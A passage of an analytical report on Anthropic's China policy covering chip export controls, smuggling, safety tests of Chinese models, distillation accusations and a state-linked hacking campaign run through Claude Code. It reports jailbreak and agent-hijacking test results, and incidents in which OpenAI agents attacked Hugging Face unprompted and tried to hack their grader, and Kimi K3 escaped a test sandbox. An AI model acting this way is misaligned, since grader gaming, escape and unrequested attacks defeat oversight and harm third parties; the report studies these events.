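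President Trump went against the first request within the month. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, officials would review license applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be denied, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), also required an independent lab to test every shipment before it left the country, and applicants to list any remote users in China and seven other places. Days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling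 such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November, Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, announced that the sales had stopped. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had also dropped these sales from its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Huang has since returned, and the law still allows the sales.

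Anthropic has also backed two bills in Congress. The OVERWATCH bill would let lawmakers review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as they can with arms sales. The MATCH bill would press allied countries to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Anthropic's support for restrictions led to suspicion that it also wanted a ban on open-weight models. Amodei denied this in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*).

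| Anthropic's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ban the H20 (early 2025) | The government restricted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer |
| Keep and tighten the AI Diffusion Rule (April 2025) | The government declined to enforce it in May 2025 and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| Refuse H200-class sales (December 2025, January 2026) | The government allowed them; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
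| Close remote access to chips (December 2025) | A rule of November 2026 requires licenses |
| Align allied equipment controls (December 2025) | The MATCH bill would press allies to do so |
| Give Congress a say over chip sales (OVERWATCH bill) | The rule changes of 2026 came from the executive branch instead |

Anthropic had little success for most of this period, then got one of its main requests in November 2026. It is hard to credit its lobbying for that, because the government acted during a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

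The November rule covers smaller amounts of computing power than its term "significant" suggests. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, under 2 percent of the fleet that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between sites that work as one. Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

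The rules for direct sales are looser. Blackwell chips remain off limits to China, but officials can still license sales of the H200. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licenses for advanced chips, wherever they are.

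### The compute figures in the 2028 paper

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two possible worlds in 2028. In the first, the United States has the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, because governments have tightened chip controls, curbed distillation and sped up their own use of AI. In the second, governments have left loopholes in the controls or loosened them, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster. Huawei and Alibaba fill the data centers of poorer countries with older chips, which China can spare because its own developers use American ones.

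Three policies change between the two scenarios, so the difference in outcome does not isolate the effect of chip controls. The second scenario is also close to the present, since Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American systems were only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic is therefore mostly warning that the current situation might persist while AI grows more powerful.

Anthropic bases its claim that China is short of compute on three projections. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. If the United States tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

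The Huawei percentages are forecasts from an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps. They compare the total processing performance of the chips each company plans to make in a year. That measure leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and software, all of which affect how much useful work a cluster can do. The comparison also omits other Chinese chipmakers, which makes China look weaker, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which makes the United States look weaker. Huawei's share can halve even while its output grows, if Nvidia's output grows fast enough.

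The 11-fold figure comes from a separate study and compares the compute that each country can use, so it need not match the ratio between two manufacturers. It estimates the advantage the United States would have under policies that Anthropic was asking for, not the advantage it had in May 2026.

Chhabra's earlier testimony is hard to reconcile with any of this. He said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that America probably produced a hundred times as many chips. Multiplied together, those figures put China's output at about a quarter of one percent of America's, whereas the roadmap comparison puts Huawei's alone at 4 percent of Nvidia's. Both estimates show China far behind in chips, but they differ by a factor of sixteen, which is a reason not to rely on any single ratio.

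Anthropic does not show how it derives a lead of 12 to 24 months from compute, but the estimate can be roughly checked with Amodei's numbers. If the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log *R* / log *g* years. With *g* at 4, the follower lags by 12 months if the leader has 4 times as much compute, and by 24 months if it has 16 times as much. An 11-fold gap gives a lag of about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range.

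The check assumes that the follower spends the same share of its chips on training as the leader does and learns of each efficiency gain at the same time. If both sides also triple their supply of chips every year, an 11-fold shortage creates a lag of only about 12 months. The lag would be shorter still if AI were speeding up AI research, although more would happen in each month. Distillation shortens it further. Anthropic's range is plausible if everything it asks for works, and the lower end looks easier to defend than the upper.

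### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang has argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He gave the Senate Banking Committee a fuller version on December 3 (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than anyone else. At the hearing, he argued that American companies should be allowed to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable".

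Huang and Anthropic both want the United States to have more and better chips than China. They disagree about whether a chip one generation old threatens that advantage, and about what American companies gain by selling it to China. Huang argues that developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep doing so, which brings in money for research and leaves China dependent on an American supplier.

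Chhabra replied that China plans to buy foreign chips only until it can make its own, and will then drive foreign suppliers out, as Chhabra says it did with 5G telephone networks. On this view, selling H200s creates no lasting dependence and helps Chinese developers during the very years when they are short of compute. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic buys them in a market where they are scarce.

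A more serious objection is that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Chinese developers that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei despite the flaws in its chips, which gives Huawei money, a captive market and demanding customers. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in the industry years before the controls, through programs such as Made in China 2025, and that China still cannot make enough advanced chips. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

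This reply shows that China wanted its own chips all along, but the controls may still have sped up the effort, because a company can want to replace a supplier for years and move much faster once the supplier cuts it off. Anthropic's case is stronger on equipment. Making the most advanced chips in quantity requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits using light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot legally sell them to China. Chinese companies also struggle to mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. More customers for Huawei will not quickly solve either problem.

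Chhabra called chipmaking equipment the most durable leverage the United States has, because a country can smuggle or stockpile finished chips but has great difficulty copying a full set of tools. If that is right, the chip controls can work for several years before Chinese factories catch up. That would suit a policy aimed at 2028 quite well, but it would not keep powerful AI from Beijing permanently.

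### Smuggled and rented chips

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued that smuggling could not defeat the controls. Smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hiding $10 billion worth would be hard and $100 billion harder, and moving a million chips might be physically difficult. He took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working. The company reportedly had some H100s, which the United States had banned from the start, H800s, which it had banned in 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. He reasoned that if DeepSeek could easily get smuggled chips, it would have had only H100s.

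Later evidence counts against this argument. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary that marks the figure as unconfirmed. A modern AI chip draws about 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so this would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Amodei's own figures imply a price of about $20,000 per chip, which would put the total at $15 billion to $20 billion. If the estimate is even roughly right, chips have been smuggled on about the scale he thought was not possible.

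They failed to hide it, however, and Amodei's prediction was partly about hiding. But detection matters only if someone acts on it in time. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". In December 2026 Huang regretfully told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the chips are diverted further down the supply chain, among buyers who are not Nvidia's customers and whom it struggles to identify. Nvidia has developed software to help locate its chips, though not every customer or country will accept it.

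Renting restricted chips in data centers abroad was easier than smuggling them, and until November 2026 the rules did not clearly forbid it. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to such chips. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

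Anthropic wants to address both problems with more money for enforcement and fewer loopholes. The November rule gives a first indication of the likely effects. Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, banks suspended related loans, and SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or canceled. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them in foreign data centers. They would then need more chips inside China, which they could get from Huawei, from smugglers, or legally from Nvidia if it resumed H200 sales. Closing the rental route therefore makes the decision on H200 sales more important.

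The evasion is also evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies, which would have little reason to pay smugglers or train their best models in another country if Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough. Executives at leading Chinese labs have named compute as a main constraint and blamed export controls for it, though Anthropic selected the quotations. Even controls that are widely evaded can raise costs and cause delays, but it is much harder to tell how many months those delays add to the lead.

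### What the gap between models can show

Observers can compare Chinese and American models by ranking the current ones or by measuring the lag, which is how long a Chinese model takes to match the level an American model has reached. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek lagged by 7 to 10 months, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that Chinese labs lagged by at least several months. Both estimates come from a company that competes with the Chinese labs and campaigns for export controls, and they are too vague to show whether the lead grew or shrank in between.

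One outside ranking fits Anthropic's argument less well. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI were offering, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). The best American models may still be ahead, because American companies sell many older and smaller models alongside their best. They also hold back some of their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so a ranking of public models can make China look closer than it is. Even so, Amodei had expected the period when several companies could catch up to pass quickly, and eighteen months later a Chinese lab could still outrank most of their models.

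Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs stay close through smuggled and rented chips and through distillation. That may well be true, and the smuggling estimates support it. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because a widening gap can be credited to the controls and the lack of one can be blamed on loopholes. Chhabra preferred to ask where the United States would be without any controls, which is the right comparison, but nobody can observe it. A lag of several months could mean that the controls have held China back by a year, or that they have achieved very little against a rival with excellent engineers.

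Timing adds to the difficulty, because a model released in late 2026 was trained on chips that its developer bought or rented over the previous year or two, under older rules. The remote-access rule cannot yet have affected the comparison, since data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain licenses.

That rule could still provide a better test than anything so far, because it suddenly closes a route that large Chinese developers relied on. If chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks, Chinese developers should fall further behind during 2027, unless smuggling or licensed sales make up for the loss. A slowdown by American developers, which Amodei has been calling for since September, would make the result harder to interpret, because Chinese models could then draw closer even if the controls were working as he intended.

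## What Anthropic says about Chinese models and companies

Besides arguing for chip controls, Anthropic makes three claims about Chinese AI: Chinese models are less safe than American ones, Chinese companies copy American models, and the Chinese state uses AI against others. Anthropic's May 2026 paper includes all three, but each needs its own evidence and supports a different policy. Unsafe models are a reason to require developers in every country to meet testing standards. Copying is a reason for American companies to police their accounts better. Only the Chinese state's conduct is a reason to keep powerful AI out of China even if Chinese developers are careful and honest.

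### How readily the models give dangerous help

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would produce information about bioweapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said it did worse than basically any model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think current models were dangerous in this way yet, but said they might be later that year or the next. He gave no scores for DeepSeek or the other models.

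The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports CAISI's comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its training to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

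CAISI also tested whether agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, would follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

These are large differences, but all four American models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and all the Chinese ones came from DeepSeek. The test conditions may also have differed. CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' own services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, but it can only have done that with DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, because the other American models' weights are not public. Some of the American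 scores may therefore include protections outside the model, such as classifiers. Testing an open-weight model without its maker's protections is still reasonable, since anyone can run it that way.

CAISI did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", but the political context doesn't make them wrong. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI reported that a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused every harmful request made directly, but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time.

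Tests that cover more companies show a less clear difference between the two countries' models. In one, the network company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The program broke DeepSeek's model every time and OpenAI's o1 26 percent of the time, SecurityWeek reported. Its success rate against the other models ranged from 36 to 96 percent, so at least one of DeepSeek's competitors was almost as easy to break.

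Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, scored models from 15 developers worldwide. It reported in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that 40 percent of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards and 20 percent scored below 60. Of the model families it tracked, which included Google's, only Claude and GPT stayed above 80 throughout.

A Beijing group has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic, so this is good evidence that Claude has strong safeguards. It is weaker evidence of a gap between countries, because Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of nearly everyone on refusals. Comparing Chinese labs with only those two companies makes the Chinese labs look worse than a comparison with American labs in general would.

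As a more recent example, Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic does not give the rates.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but its attacks were much less effective than those of the best American models. On 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The leading models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached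 step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so these results can't show which country's models refuse more often. But they show why a compliance rate alone is a poor measure of danger. A model that helps everyone but is mediocre at hacking may do less harm than an excellent one that occasionally fails to refuse. Any reassurance from this is temporary, because Chinese models are improving and Moonshot cannot recall weights it has published. The British institute sees a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in such models, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

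### Safety work in China

Anthropic writes that growing concern about safety among Chinese researchers has not led to practices on par with those of American labs. Its main evidence is that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Labs may run evaluations they don't publish, and Anthropic gives no matching count for American labs.

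Some testing in China happens out of public view. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute. CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but it has kept most of the reported results anonymous. This supports Anthropic's complaint about secrecy and its view that the models have problems. It also shows that the number of labs that publish results understates how much testing happens.

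Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely follow the ones developers worldwide had made at a summit in Seoul, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was also patchy among companies elsewhere.

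In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that the lab's research had moved closer to American and British work in both the risks it studied and its methods.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies in both countries. No Chinese company reached the top three in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the reviewers praised China's binding rules on labeling AI content and reporting incidents. They thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. American companies rely more on policies they write themselves. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed, but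 describes the industry's frameworks in general as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

Anthropic's count of published results is also becoming outdated. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, report a new version of a national AI safety framework in September 2026, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and a new safety department at ByteDance. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models it monitors, but safety against loss of control was not. An issue of the newsletter also reported that a state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

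Moonshot has since done something about this problem. In October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. This kind of safeguard suits an open-weight model because users can fairly easily remove a trained habit of refusing, but they would have to teach the model skills it never learned.

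On Moonshot's own test, the filtered model scored 81 percent and an unfiltered version 90.5 percent, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The previous model had scored 33 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filter therefore had a modest effect, removing about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists, a limit that rises whenever another open or closed model gets better at hacking.

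Moonshot may also have been responding to the government. A week earlier, according to InternetUA, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware, with restrictions on tools that automatically find software flaws. Whatever its motive, Moonshot gave up some capability in its best open-weight model for safety and said so publicly. This is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese labs won't make such sacrifices, but one small reduction in one model doesn't show that they usually will.

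### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Most of this evidence concerns misuse, meaning what a model will do for a malicious person. Alignment is a separate problem, because a misaligned model pursues something nobody asked for. A lab can be good at preventing misuse but bad at alignment. The most serious known alignment failure of 2026 happened at an American company.

In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that evaluated their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the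 same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had been its own. Anthropic's incidents arose in its cybersecurity evaluations, and the company has published a post about its investigation.

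The Chinese model Kimi K3 has caused a similar incident on a smaller scale. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), it exploited a configuration error during cybersecurity tests to get out of a British test environment and reach the internet. It did no direct harm.

Part of Anthropic's argument for an American lead is that where people build the most capable systems helps determine whether those systems are safe, though it never claimed that American labs had solved alignment. The best American labs have a real advantage in getting models to refuse malicious requests, but nobody has shown that they have one in keeping agents under control. The public record can't settle whether they do, because the United States has the most capable agents and its companies publish a good deal about their failures, while Chinese labs might have had incidents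 that outsiders never heard about. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticizes the debate in both capitals that summer for focusing on who was winning the race and by what margin.

### The distillation accusations

Anthropic used to be more cautious about alleging distillation. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei in February 2025 about reports that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, he said he had not looked closely and couldn't say whether they were accurate. A year later, Anthropic was making distillation accusations itself.

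Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude to train their own models, as Rowe (2026) reported in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had done the same on a larger scale, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September it accused seven labs, according to ClawBeat's news summary *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The US government also accused Chinese firms of distillation that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

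| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 fake accounts, over 16 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 25,000 fake accounts, nearly 29 million exchanges |
| September 8 | US agencies | Six Chinese companies | – |
| September | Anthropic | Seven labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign |

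An exchange here is one request to Claude and its answer. The 29 million exchanges in the June accusation average about 1,160 for each of the 25,000 accounts between April and June, or perhaps 15 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests, which helps explain why a company might not notice such a campaign for weeks.

Anthropic alleges that the labs used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the credentials software uses to connect to a model. It says they also fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, and bought transcripts from resellers. Some secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Anthropic says the largest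 campaign targeted Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and Moonshot did not answer Forkast's questions about the allegations or its training process. The Global Times article, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. The technique is common, but Tian's answer does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts and stolen credentials.

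The evidence is good enough to believe that large-scale copying took place. American agencies made similar accusations, though they have their own reasons to blame China, and none of the accused companies specifically denied the claims to these reporters. The evidence is weakest on who was behind the accounts, because the account records are Anthropic's and outsiders have to trust the company.

It is much less clear how much the copying helped. EconoTimes notes that neither the government nor Anthropic has measured the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 2,000 words, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 300 billion words, while developers pretrain their models on many trillions. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could be very useful in the later stage of training, when a model learns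 to reason and to work as an agent, because that stage needs far fewer but much better examples. Some of the exchanges may also have been used only to answer customers, not to train a model.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder argues that K3's weak hacking results fit this accusation. That makes some sense, since a model trained on another model's public answers would learn little about subjects that model refuses to discuss. But a lab that was short of chips or had concentrated on ordinary coding might get the same results.

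Amodei suggested a better check in the ChinaTalk interview. A distilled model tends to pick up the mannerisms of the model it learned from, so researchers could generate many answers from both and look for a statistical resemblance. If this test were reliable, outsiders could use it on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without seeing Anthropic's records.

Anthropic calls distillation attacks "systematic industrial espionage", but in the same paper it asks Congress to clarify in law that they are illegal. Paying with a stolen credit card is plainly a crime, but training a model on answers that someone paid for, against the seller's terms, is a breach of contract, and it is evidently less clear whether it is also a crime. Calling all of it espionage makes a commercial dispute sound like a national security matter before anyone has shown how much the copying contributed to China's military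 or intelligence services.

### The hacking campaign of 2025

Anthropic has more direct evidence of hostile conduct by the Chinese state. In September 2025 it detected hackers who had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into carrying out cyberattacks largely autonomously. It announced this in November, and in December Chhabra told the Senate that the company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. He called the campaign the first documented case of AI-orchestrated cyber espionage.

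The hackers targeted about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for strategic decisions. The AI found weaknesses, exploited them, and documented the credentials it stole and the systems it broke into. At the peak, it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

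In the testimony, Chhabra did not explain how Anthropic traced the group to the Chinese government, name the victims, or say how many of the attacks succeeded. The percentage is also hard to interpret because Chhabra did not say how the company counted. An AI might do 90 percent of the steps in an operation while people do the difficult 10 percent. Readers have to take the central claim on trust, though attribution is hard in cyber espionage and a company may have good reasons to keep its methods secret.

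Even if every detail is right, the campaign is an awkward example for Anthropic because the hackers used an American model. It shows that Chinese state hackers will use AI against others, which few people doubted, but not that they needed a Chinese frontier model or that an American model's safeguards would stop them in time.

The case does support keeping powerful models closed. Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing and cut them off because they were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company could have noticed. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, says that at least seven Chinese developers have formidable models and release them with open weights. Hackers of any nationality can use those models, so the danger does not depend on whether the Chinese government is involved.

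### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or another restricted region. Chhabra said Anthropic did this because Chinese companies were setting up subsidiaries abroad to get access to American AI, while Chinese law could still compel them to share data and work with the military and intelligence services. Chhabra also said Anthropic did not want Claude to help Chinese platforms win customers around the world.

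The ban is stricter than what Amodei had proposed seven months earlier, when he told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent time on a model to people in China for drug development or energy production, while blocking military uses. He called this "a useful form of trade" and said it should happen. Chhabra said that Anthropic regrets how its restrictions affect well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers, whom he described as victims of their own government's system.

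Chhabra said that the company had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest", and that to its knowledge no other frontier developer had gone as far. He gave the senators no figure for the lost revenue. The ban also had some commercial value, because it gave Anthropic a clear rule for closing the accounts of Chinese competitors, some of which it later accused of distilling Claude, and denied them a good tool for building their own products. The 24,000 fake accounts suggest that the ban did little to stop anyone willing to lie.

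A company that sincerely wanted to keep frontier models from Chinese firms would ask for similar restrictions across the industry, as Chhabra did, because the customers it barred could otherwise switch to OpenAI or Google. Such restrictions would also make Anthropic's competitors bear the same cost, and a cynic can say that this is why he asked for them.

### Whether self-interest explains the claims

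Chinese models are now serious competition for Anthropic. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its ability to work as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes foreign demand as Chinese labs' main source of growth, since general-purpose chatbots earn little in China. If Western governments discouraged the use of Chinese models, these labs would lose sales, and Anthropic could expect to gain some of them.

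In the better of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese AI companies do not compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Chhabra told the Senate that the "natural outcome" of the standards he proposed for trustworthy AI would be a stronger preference for American models in allied markets. The standards would ask developers to test their models before release and publish the results, which Anthropic already does.

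Karpf makes the charge more broadly, arguing that every proposal in Amodei's plan for pacing benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

One test of the charge is whether Anthropic held its views before it stood to gain from them. In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek became famous, Amodei urged democracies to secure a lead in AI. In early 2025, he said DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to join the handful that could make near-frontier models. His general position on China is therefore older than any serious Chinese threat to Anthropic's sales. The accusations against particular companies came later, as those companies became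 stronger competitors. That could be because the copying grew, Anthropic got better at detecting it, or Anthropic had more reason to complain.

Another test is whether Anthropic holds American companies to the same standard. Amodei did so after the Hugging Face incident, and he included his own company. The May paper does this less well, because it compares Chinese labs with "US frontier models" or with American labs as a group, although American developers differ widely in how well their models resist misuse. A company concerned only with safety would have as much reason to publicize the failures of a careless American competitor as those of a Chinese one. Anthropic might answer that American companies at least fall under laws that the United States can change. That is true, but it concerns jurisdiction rather than the safety of the models.

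Amodei told ChinaTalk that he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's methods for making AI systems more reliable. That was easy to say, but it would be an odd hope for someone who wanted Chinese models to stay unsafe so that customers would avoid them. Anthropic's decision to bar Chinese-owned customers is the best evidence of its sincerity so far, because it meant giving up revenue. To judge how strong that evidence is, an outsider would need to know how much those customers were spending, how fast their spending was growing, and how much Anthropic expected to save by making its models harder to copy.

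Anthropic's future behavior will reveal more than its past statements. Anthropic could use Kimi K3.1 Pro and the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an occasion to say whether it would assess Chinese labs more favorably if they became more careful. It could also let an independent body examine the account records behind its distillation accusations, and publish its bioweapons tests of Chinese models next to the same tests of models from Google, Meta and xAI. Both steps would carry some commercial risk, since the results might favor its competitors.

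## What the Responsible Scaling Policy says about rivals

If Chinese labs are as careless as Anthropic says, its Responsible Scaling Policy has to work even if some developers are not cautious. Every version of the policy has allowed for this, but the current one gives Anthropic more leeway than the first. In 2023, Anthropic said it would relax its safeguards only in an emergency that threatened the whole world. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay its most advanced models only if it is clearly ahead of every competitor or if its closest competitors are careful too.

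### The emergency exception of 2023

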